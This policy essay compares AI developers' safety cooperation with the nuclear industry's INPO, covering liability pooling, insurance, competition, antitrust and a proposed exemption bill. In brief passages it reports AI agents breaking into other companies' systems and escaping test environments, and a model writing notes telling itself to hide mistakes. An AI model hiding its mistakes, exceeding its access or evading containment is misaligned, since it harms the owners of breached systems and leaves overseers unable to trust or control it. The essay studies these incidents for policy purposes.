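The European Commission's reported plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence that one company's accident harms others, because each company would be answering for break-ins by its own agents. The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information from the two companies and is assessing their replies. Either could be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly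 sales.

OpenAI's accident contributed to Anthropic's trouble by prompting the search that uncovered Anthropic's own break-ins. If Anthropic had searched less carefully, it might have had less to explain to the Commission. The investigations could also affect developers that have had no incident. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and the investigations may settle it. If the Commission decides that the Act does cover them, every developer subject to it will have to take that decision into account.

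In the United States, the White House's December accord on safety auditors and California's November recommendations also cover companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. The events of 2026 give clearer evidence that an accident can harm other companies through new regulation than in any other way.

### Public trust

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that more than half of Americans supported building more nuclear plants in the early 1970s. By 1984, five years after Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds were opposed. The article also cites an analysis that associated the accident with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. This association doesn't prove that lost trust caused the whole decline, since new plants were also expensive.

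The 2011 Fukushima accident shows how much operators can lose when a government stops trusting the technology. Eight Japanese companies owned reactors that went out of service after the accident. Utility Dive reports that they spent up to $1 billion per reactor and an estimated $17 billion in total over the following years.

CNAS argues that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust in the same way. Many Americans are already uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent said it was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The following month, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. The polls covered AI in general, so they don't measure how much the incidents at OpenAI contributed to these views, or whether people hold other developers responsible for them.

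Distrust also affects the two industries differently. A utility needs public permission to build a reactor, so hostile voters can stop it from growing. AI developers do not need a comparable licence to release a model in the United States, and someone who dislikes AI may keep using it at work. But developers need data centres, which often need official approval. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the Medicare breach intensified scrutiny of data centre approvals in Australia. Local opposition to a data centre could hurt a developer even if its own models had caused no harm.

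### Pooled liability

US nuclear operators share liability under the Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957. Operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each plant site against claims from the public. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all large reactors split the excess equally per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because operators owe them only after an accident.

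Under eCFR's *Title 10*, the federal rules for nuclear energy, an operator can currently owe up to $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, but no more than $24,714,000 of that in any one year. Paying the full amount would therefore take more than six years. A 5 percent surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers of insurance could provide about $16.3 billion for a single accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

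A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.6 billion, before the surcharge, for an accident at a competitor's plant. Operators must show the NRC every year that they could pay. If an operator fails to pay after an accident, the NRC can pay on its behalf and claim the money back. It can suspend or terminate the operator's licence if the operator doesn't repay it.

The retrospective premium does not depend on an operator's safety record. Even the safest company therefore has reason to worry about the worst-run plant, but it gets no discount for being safe. Reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from the shared layer, so some of the small designs under development would not contribute.

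No accident has been expensive enough to trigger the shared payments. After Three Mile Island, the insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, less than the $140 million then available in the first layer, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A Substack essay by aashishreddy argues that the threat of these payments still encouraged operators to monitor one another and helped create INPO. Rules on guaranteeing the premiums did exist by 1977, two years before the accident. But the utilities also feared that another accident would close the industry, and that fear alone could explain INPO's creation.

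The Act also limits how much of an accident's cost operators share. Damage to the public from Fukushima, where three reactors released radiation, has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The liability limit for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. Critics call this limit a subsidy.

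AI developers have no such arrangement. If an OpenAI agent caused $10 billion of damage, no common fund would require Google or Anthropic to contribute. Existing lawsuits also target individual companies. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). These suits are unrelated to the agents' break-ins. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026), and only OpenAI would have to pay and comply.

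OpenAI responded that it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". A company in legal trouble has a reason to want rules for everyone, since they would impose similar costs on its competitors. Levy reports that Meta did much the same after agreeing in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social networks. The settlement's safety measures did not bind other companies, but Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar ones. Lawsuits against one company can therefore lead to pressure on others, even if they owe nothing.

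Congress could create a liability pool for AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to AI among the four industries it examines, because either technology could do more harm than its whole industry could pay for. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum equally funded a pool the size of Price-Anderson's $15 billion shared layer, each would owe $2.5 billion. The largest could afford that, but it would be hard to decide when they owed it. As aashishreddy points out, investigators can trace harm from a reactor failure fairly clearly, whereas an AI model might contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. For AI, insurers also lack the long record of stable designs and past failures that helps them price nuclear risk.

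### Insurance and capital

According to *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three-Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, the company that owned the plant cut its dividend and told shareholders in May 1979 that it faced bankruptcy unless the government helped with the costs.

The Three Mile Island accident also hurt other utilities financially. Bowen, Castanias and Daley, in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1983), found that US utility shares fell by more than general market movements would explain, especially at companies that had or planned nuclear plants. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986) found that investors demanded higher returns on all US electric utilities' bonds, with the largest increase for nuclear utilities. Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, summarise both studies.

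The evidence on the long-term cost of raising money from shareholders is mixed. Bowen and colleagues found a lasting increase in the utilities' market risk, the risk that investors cannot avoid by owning many different shares. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* found no significant change in beta, the usual measure of that risk, and called a nuclear accident "a firm specific phenomenon". Shareholders can lose money once, when they learn that an industry will be less profitable, without demanding a higher return afterwards.

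The effect also depends on where a company operates. Ferstl and colleagues found that the Fukushima accident lowered the share prices of nuclear utilities in Japan, France and Germany, but they could not confirm an effect in the United States. They attribute the strong reactions to investors expecting those countries to change their policies. If they are right, one company's accident lowers the share prices of others largely because investors expect governments to act against the rest of the industry.

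The AI industry could still raise large sums from investors after the summer's break-ins. In November 2026, only months after disclosing break-ins by its own agents, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The price might have been higher without the incidents.

Insurance could spread the costs more directly, as it does for nuclear operators. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every operator to insure its site against cleanup costs after an accident. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and only NEIL, the utilities' mutual insurer, provides the cover, so it could ask all its members for money after a large loss at one plant. AI developers have no mutual insurer. A commercial insurer that had paid a very large claim to one developer might charge the others more, but it might also raise premiums only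 for the developer it considered careless.

### Direct harm

The accident at Three Mile Island harmed other companies through people's reactions, though it did not damage their plants. Regulators wrote rules, voters lost confidence and investors sold shares.

An AI accident could directly damage another developer's systems, because the companies rely on much of the same infrastructure. If OpenAI's agents had inserted malicious code into the software that Hugging Face distributes, other developers might have downloaded it. The power cut that Bhardwaj fears would shut down any data centre on the affected grid that lacked enough backup power, whichever company it belonged to.

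An accident that damages a service several developers use could harm them all, even if neither the government nor the public blames the whole industry. This risk gives developers a practical reason to warn one another while an incident is still under way. But a developer could protect itself against much of the danger with backups, its own copies of important software and careful checks on anything it downloads. The 2026 incidents show that agents can break into a shared service, but not that the damage would spread to other developers.

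### When a rival's accident is an opportunity

A nuclear operator in 1979 could expect to win few customers from a rival that had an accident, since households generally bought electricity from their local utility. But an AI customer can switch from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini almost immediately. The eight states allege in their lawsuits that ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, so its competitors could gain many users if it lost the public's trust.

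Fukushima shows that an accident can benefit companies selling a substitute. On the first two trading days after the disaster, a global index of nuclear companies fell by 7.71 and 5.35 percent, while an index of clean energy companies rose by 4.55 and 4.63 percent (Ferstl and colleagues). The substitutes for nuclear power came from other industries, so nuclear operators had little to gain from another operator's accident. In AI, the closest substitute for one company's model is usually another company's model. A developer might therefore expect to benefit from a rival's failure.

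People who make this argument are thinking of accidents that embarrass one company but leave customers wanting AI, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice or an agent stealing some data. All the incidents of 2026 were roughly this size. In reply, Bhardwaj and CNAS point to large disasters in critical infrastructure, health care or biotechnology. After such a disaster, governments might restrict every frontier model, leaving customers nowhere to switch to. Kierans and colleagues go further and compare a reactor meltdown to a takeover by a misaligned AI system, after which no company could profit.

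Both arguments can be right about the accidents they describe. Three Mile Island is one of the harder cases in between. It had no detectable effect on health and cost the insurance pools only $71 million, yet it changed the whole industry. Physical damage therefore doesn't reliably predict how far an accident's consequences will spread. It may matter more whether people think one company was careless or the technology itself is out of control. The 2026 break-ins could be interpreted either way. OpenAI had ignored warnings, but Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies' systems, which makes it harder to treat the problem as OpenAI's alone.

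Even the prospect of a shared catastrophe may not make companies careful enough. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between an accident that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. When it decides how much to spend on safety, it can ignore any damage beyond what it could pay, including most of the harm to its competitors. It still benefits from making bankruptcy less likely, so aashishreddy overstates the case in arguing that, once possible damages exceed what a company could pay, further spending on safety no longer lowers its expected costs.

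One developer's accident is therefore most likely to harm the others if it is a disaster of a kind that has not yet happened, and least likely to if it is one of the smaller failures that developers see now. This is a problem for a peer body, which would learn mostly from small failures. INPO's members report a damaged generator because they know a similar fault could one day contribute to an accident that hurts them all. AI developers would need to see an agent's escape from a test environment in the same way, even when the immediate effect is that a rival's customers move to them.

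## Whether product competition stops companies from sharing

A developer that fears a rival's accident still has to weigh that fear against the competitive advantage it could lose by warning the rival. For most of INPO's history, US utilities had little to lose by warning one another because they had local monopolies and regulated prices. A utility in Georgia could use a lesson from one in Ohio without taking any of its customers.

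AI developers compete for the same customers, and making a model safer often makes it a better product too. Businesses want a model that follows instructions reliably and doesn't invent facts, so a company that explains how it trained one gives away part of its advantage. Reports of failures can also reveal how a model works. When OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had written notes telling itself to hide mistakes, competitors also learned that the model writes summaries for its own later use. Rivals who hear only that a new model can do something dangerous still learn that the ability is achievable.

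### When sharing pays

Suppose one of n companies has learned a safety lesson and is deciding whether to pass it on to the other n − 1. The lesson would lower each rival's probability of a serious accident by d. An accident at any rival would cost the company L, for example through new rules or lost public trust. Sharing costs c, which includes staff time, legal risk and any sales lost to a rival that puts the information to commercial use. A company that cares only about money should share if

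(n − 1) × d × L > c

The left side is the expected loss the company avoids by making its rivals safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five companies, the lesson cuts the accident risk of each of the company's four rivals by 0.5 percentage points, and a rival's accident would cost the company $20 billion. The benefit is 4 × 0.005 × $20 billion, or $400 million, so the company should share if doing so costs less than that.

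The answer changes quickly with L and c. The following figures, also invented, keep five companies and a 0.5-point reduction in risk.

| Loss from a rival's accident (L) | Expected benefit of sharing | If sharing costs $10 million | If sharing costs $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $400 million | Share | Withhold |
| $2 billion | $40 million | Share | Withhold |
| $200 million | $4 million | Withhold | Withhold |
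| −$1 billion, because the rival's customers switch to the company | −$20 million | Withhold | Withhold |

With these values of n and d, a company has to lose more than 50 times as much from a rival's accident as it loses by sharing. A utility could meet that test easily, because its c was little more than the time it took to write a report. INPO's size also helps, because with 22 members and the same d, the loss from an accident has to be only about ten times the loss from sharing. A group of five or six AI developers gets less protection from each report, so each developer has to lose less by sending one, or the shared danger has to be greater.

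A company may prefer to take lessons without giving any, even when everyone would gain from an exchange. Suppose each of the five companies has one lesson, sharing it costs that company $500 million, and an accident would cost the company responsible $50 billion. If all five share, each company's own risk falls by 2 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion to it. The lower risk at its four rivals is worth another $1.6 billion to it. After subtracting the $500 million cost of sharing its own lesson, each company is $2.1 billion better off.

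If a company keeps its lesson to itself while the others share, its own risk still falls by 2 points, which is worth $1 billion. Its rivals become slightly less safe than if it had shared, so their lower risk is worth only $1.2 billion to it. But it pays nothing, so it ends up $2.2 billion better off. Every company can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, no lessons are shared and none of them gains.

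A club can change this by giving lessons only to members that contribute. In the example, a company shut out of the exchange would lose the $1 billion benefit to its own safety, so sharing would become the better choice by $900 million. INPO similarly requires members to file event reports and can suspend one that does not cooperate, but the Frontier Model Forum's exchange is voluntary. A club with such a rule would also need inspectors or whistleblowers to uncover hidden lessons, because it cannot expel a member for hiding one that nobody else knows about.

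Under this condition, a company's interest can also differ from the public's, because L covers only the sharer's losses. A lesson that could save many lives may still fail the test. But c can be negative. Amodei says that customers, the media and recruits sometimes reward a company for a responsible practice. He adds that this works best for the leading company, although staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. A company that publishes a new safety method may therefore gain by it, but customers seem less likely to reward a company for admitting that it ignored three alarms.

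### Nuclear plants that had to compete

The US nuclear industry has been through something close to an experiment on competition. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, as electricity markets opened up, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers that had to accept market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences. She measured how safety changed at the plants that utilities sold, then subtracted the change over the same period at plants that stayed under price regulation. This removes trends that affected the whole country, such as better equipment or stricter inspections. She also accounted for differences in the plants' technology and size.

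Safety did not get worse at the plants facing market prices, and it may have improved. In her summary of the work, Hausman (2014) reports fewer fires, fewer of the more serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure among workers, and fewer "initiating events", unplanned changes in power that point to a malfunction. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that the same sales raised output by 10 percentage points, so the plants ran more without having more safety problems.

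Her explanation is that shutdowns became expensive. A nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so an owner selling at market prices makes a large profit each day the plant runs and loses that profit each day it is shut for repairs. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs from customers, so it had less reason to avoid shutdowns. The new owners may therefore have improved maintenance to increase profit, and safety improved as a result.

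Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated Hausman's analysis after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on initiating events, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a published comment (2019). It is therefore uncertain whether competition made plants safer, but neither analysis found that it made them more dangerous.

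Hausman's caveats matter more for AI than for nuclear power. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she assumed that it rises and falls with smaller mishaps. Her explanation also depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, because otherwise the owner might keep running it for profit. No US agency has that power over a frontier developer. An AI company whose agents break out of a test environment may lose a few days of testing, but its existing products stay on sale.

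The study also measured safety at individual plants, not how much they shared with one another. INPO kept every operator as a member throughout these years, which suggests that market prices did not end the exchange. This counts against the broad claim that companies under commercial pressure stop cooperating on safety. But a plant that taught a competitor better maintenance gave away nothing its customers would notice, so the nuclear evidence does not show whether companies would share safety lessons that are part of their product.

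Companies that want to sell new kinds of reactor provide a more recent test. In April 2026, Camacho found that of the nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources was in INPO's supplier programme. Oklo, a start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join that year. Three others said joining was possible but made no commitment, and the remaining four gave no answer.

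The reasons Camacho reports have more to do with cost and timing than with trade secrets. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, said businesses question any structure that does not directly contribute to their profits, and newcomers have not yet seen what INPO could do for them. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said INPO's methods might need changes for small reactors, and the company first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee them. Aalo would keep using INPO's best practices in the meantime.

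Aalo's position is similar to that of the company in the example, which takes lessons without contributing any. Aalo would have little to contribute, since it has never run a commercial plant and so has few events to report. Its position may also be temporary. By April, INPO's supplier programme had 11 reactor vendors, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Insurers, which consult INPO's standards, may also push newcomers to join.

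### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

The most often cited AI evidence concerns Anthropic. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

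Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced a binary trigger for stopping with more flexible responses. An Anthropic executive defended the change by pointing to competitors "blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without action by regulators.

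This is good evidence that competition weakens promises to pause, but weaker evidence that it stops companies from sharing. The longer a company pauses, the more time its rivals have to overtake it, whereas reporting a leaking test environment takes some staff time and perhaps causes some embarrassment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that dropped the pledge, still has sections on publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. This is roughly what one would expect if sharing sets a company back less than pausing does.

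Nine months later, Anthropic did hold back, though no rival had agreed to do the same. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he also put the usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months.

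Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development, expect the six-week delay to have little effect on that pace. Their median estimate is that it will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the figure (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). One reason the effect is small is that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

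The same forecasters expected more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to help with capabilities research. They expected that if developers kept to such a wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

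These estimates measure how much extra time the delay gives the world, and they leave out its main stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, it may reduce a serious risk without slowing AI progress at all. The delay shows that a leading company can make a modest sacrifice despite competition, but not that it would make a large one or that rivals would follow. Amodei does not expect companies to go much further alone. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described limiting the rate of progress as something for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on, and warned that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

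### What antitrust law allows

The legal difficulty is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrict competition. US courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the reasons for them. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Either test could apply to a safety club, depending on what its members agree to do.

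Antitrust law probably permits a good deal of safety sharing already. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article by people who helped develop a proposed exemption, accepts this about information on AI security risks but argues that nobody can be sure where the limits are. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce the law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months. That is too long for a researcher who has found a flaw in a rival's model, and a cautious company lawyer may tell the researcher not to contact the rival.

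An agreement to delay a release is legally much riskier than sharing safety information. If three companies agreed to hold back their new models for a month, a court might treat this as competitors agreeing to restrict what they sell, which can be illegal even with a good motive. The rule of reason would not help much, because appeals to public safety have rarely persuaded courts applying it.

Lawyers' caution about antitrust has limited some sharing. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. They had not discussed how to counter it. The companies lose money to distillation, so commercial rivalry does not explain their silence about countering it very well.

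Other evidence suggests that antitrust law is a smaller obstacle than this. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models a year earlier without a waiver. Companies may also be using antitrust concerns as an excuse not to share. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the exemption, said that with legal protection companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent", as quoted by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026).

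An exchange that is safe under antitrust law can still give away valuable trade secrets. These ratings are rough judgements, and the details of a particular exchange could change any of them.

| What the companies exchange | Antitrust risk | Risk to trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of past break-ins and faults in test environments | Low | Low, if the sender leaves out details of the model |
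| Jailbreaks and signs of an attack | Low | Low |
| Procedures for audits, vetting staff and responding to incidents | Low | Low |
| Alignment methods and findings about training | Low | High |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Moderate, because they may reveal what a company will release and when | High |
| An agreement to delay or limit a release | High | Moderate, because members have to discuss their plans |

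Companies could share much of what went wrong in 2026 at little competitive risk, since they can describe an exposed password without explaining how they train their models. Competition is a much better reason for withholding alignment methods. Companies could share those through a neutral staff who remove identifying details, as INPO's staff do when they turn one plant's report into a lesson for the others. But with only five or six companies in the group, readers might easily guess which one a report came from.

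### The proposed exemption

Congress has dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies found that companies hesitated to warn competitors about cyberattacks, and announced that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. Their statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law, so in 2015 Congress exempted the exchange of certain cybersecurity information from antitrust law. The exemption does not cover information about other dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

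The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would extend the idea to AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in July alongside a bipartisan pair in the House. It covers six kinds of risk:

- hostile countries stealing, copying or weaponising AI in ways that threaten national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
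- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these
- weak security that could lead to any of these or benefit a hostile country

Companies could exchange information about these risks and lend one another staff, software or data to deal with them. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

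The clause on loss of oversight would probably cover a report on agents that had escaped from a test environment, including a near miss, because the bill defines a risk by what AI could do rather than by the harm it has done. The bill is broader in this respect than California's reporting law, but it would permit such a report, not require it.

Google and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, welcomed the bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). By mid-September the sponsors' text had become part of the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report, carried by Claims Journal, that cited a person familiar with the matter. The same report said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. As of August, the antitrust agencies had issued no guidance on AI, although the Trump administration had promised in April to help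 companies coordinate against distillation. Going into the autumn, the protection for developers was therefore still only a proposal, and the older law they had was written for a different problem.

### Keeping a safety club from becoming a cartel

An exemption could also protect collusion. Companies that meet to discuss dangerous models could end up discussing prices, or agree to hold back a product because none of them is ready to sell it. Aidan Gomez of Cohere and David Sacks have accused the leading developers of wanting a cartel.

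The bill sets several limits on this cooperation. The exemption for exchanging information does not allow companies to fix prices, divide up customers, boycott anyone or swap data on prices and costs. A company that receives safety information must use it for a security purpose and have internal controls that restrict other uses. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that any part of their conduct that served another purpose was insubstantial. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if the cooperation seemed likely to increase AI security risks overall, even if the companies had good intentions.

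These rules are stricter for exchanges of information than for agreements to delay a model. The explicit ban on price-fixing and the other listed practices applies only to exchanges, although a delay meant to raise prices would still fail the purpose test. Companies must notify the Justice Department of a delay but do not need its approval. The notice is exempt from public records requests, so a start-up or customer might never learn why several companies had all postponed their models. Details about how to build a weapon should stay secret, but the department could still publish the length of a delay and the general reason for it.

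The limits also do little to stop established companies from writing safety standards that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Requiring a costly test is not price-fixing, and the companies may sincerely think the test is necessary. Unlike a private club, the supervised industry body that Thomas proposes would allow potential competitors and their investors to object to an unfair major rule before it took effect.

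How much public supervision a safety club needs depends on what it does. INPO's members exchange reports after something has gone wrong and check one another's repairs, but they do not decide together when to open a plant. An AI body that kept to the same tasks would give its members few chances to restrict competition, and admitting any developer that agreed to report its own incidents would reduce that risk further. A body that also decided how fast its members could develop new models would need much closer supervision. Congress could exempt the exchange of safety reports from antitrust law now and leave agreements on the pace of development to a separate law.

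## Whether peer sharing can work without a licensing regulator and with rivals abroad

An exemption from antitrust law would let AI developers exchange safety reports, but it would not make a careless developer act on them. If an industry group expelled a member for ignoring its advice, that company could keep training and selling models. A nuclear operator that ignores INPO faces a greater risk, because the NRC can shut down its plant. INPO's members also have no foreign competitors for their customers, whereas American AI developers compete with Chinese companies that may never join such a group.

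### How INPO and the NRC dealt with Peach Bottom

The case for backing a peer-sharing group with a regulator starts from free riding. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves. A laggard can therefore save money at its peers' expense. Its peers can embarrass it, but a company that can live with embarrassment has no need to change. It has much less choice if a regulator can close it down.

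The usual nuclear example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the Philadelphia Electric Company ran in the 1980s. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, described the plant's problems in a letter of 11 January 1988 to a committee of the company's board. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors had found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the worst rating, and Pate told the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to complain about an error with the reactor's control rods. Operators at other plants had already made similar errors, and Peach Bottom had not trained its own operators to avoid them. By that autumn the rating had improved only to 4.

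The NRC's warnings were no more effective. In June 1986 it sent the company a report criticising management's defensive attitude, and in November its chairman met the chief executive privately. Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers told management about the operators' conduct and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC.

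According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. Seven days later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours; the other was already off for refuelling. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) gives the legal ground for the order, which was that the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely.

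INPO became more useful after the shutdown. The company that ran Peach Bottom blamed the operators and drew up a recovery plan that left its head office largely unchanged. In August 1987, Pate told the board's committee that the plan might well satisfy the NRC but that its improvements were unlikely to last. In September, the NRC's commissioners also refused to accept that the trouble lay mainly at the plant, and INPO's inspectors again gave Peach Bottom a rating of 5.

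Even then, the company at first refused to let INPO see its internal investigation. Pate insisted, and in December an INPO manager read a stack of interview records about seven inches thick. Between them, the witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. Pate's letter blamed head office, where nobody appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the heads of the NRC.

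Austin replied that management accepted full responsibility and was looking outside the company for someone to lead its nuclear business. The NRC imposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). It allowed a restart only after the company reported what the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* called radical changes. The reactors restarted in May and December 1989, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

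INPO had warned the company for 27 months before the shutdown without getting the plant fixed. NEIL had been entitled to INPO's evaluations since November 1984, so any pressure from the insurer was not enough either. The NRC had also been warning the company, which suggests that a regulator achieves little until it uses its power, and in this case it needed a tip from people inside the plant before it did. INPO could then explain to the board in detail what was wrong at head office, while the NRC could keep the plant shut until the board acted.

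The NRC had already closed Peach Bottom nine months before Pate asked the company to share the letter, so sharing it could not have prompted the shutdown. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice showed its assessments to the NRC, which in one case went on to order a shutdown. If they mean Peach Bottom, they have the order of events reversed.

### The chemical industry's club without sanctions

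King and Lenox studied a club that had no such power behind it. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to adopt it.

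Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies what kinds of work to do but not what results to achieve, so each company set its own targets for cutting pollution. Each company also assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside had to check it. A board member described the approach as persuasion without enforcement. The association could expel a member but had never done so over the codes, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

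King and Lenox tested whether the programme made members cleaner. Their data came from the reports factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency on toxic chemical releases, and covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity because some do far more harm per pound than others. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. They averaged the scores across each company's facilities so they could compare large and small companies in different parts of the industry.

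The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known, but they also polluted more than similar companies that stayed out. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter test, which looked only at changes within each company, the difference was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that membership had slowed improvement, but they found no sign that it had helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress even though non-members had improved faster.

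They suspected that weak companies used membership as cover. All members could display the same badge, so outsiders could not easily tell which had changed and which had only signed up. Members may instead have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully than other companies. The statistical models also explained little of the variation between companies. Emissions are a different measure from accidents, and other economists have found that members had fewer accidents than they would have had without joining, although the size of the effect depended heavily on the method.

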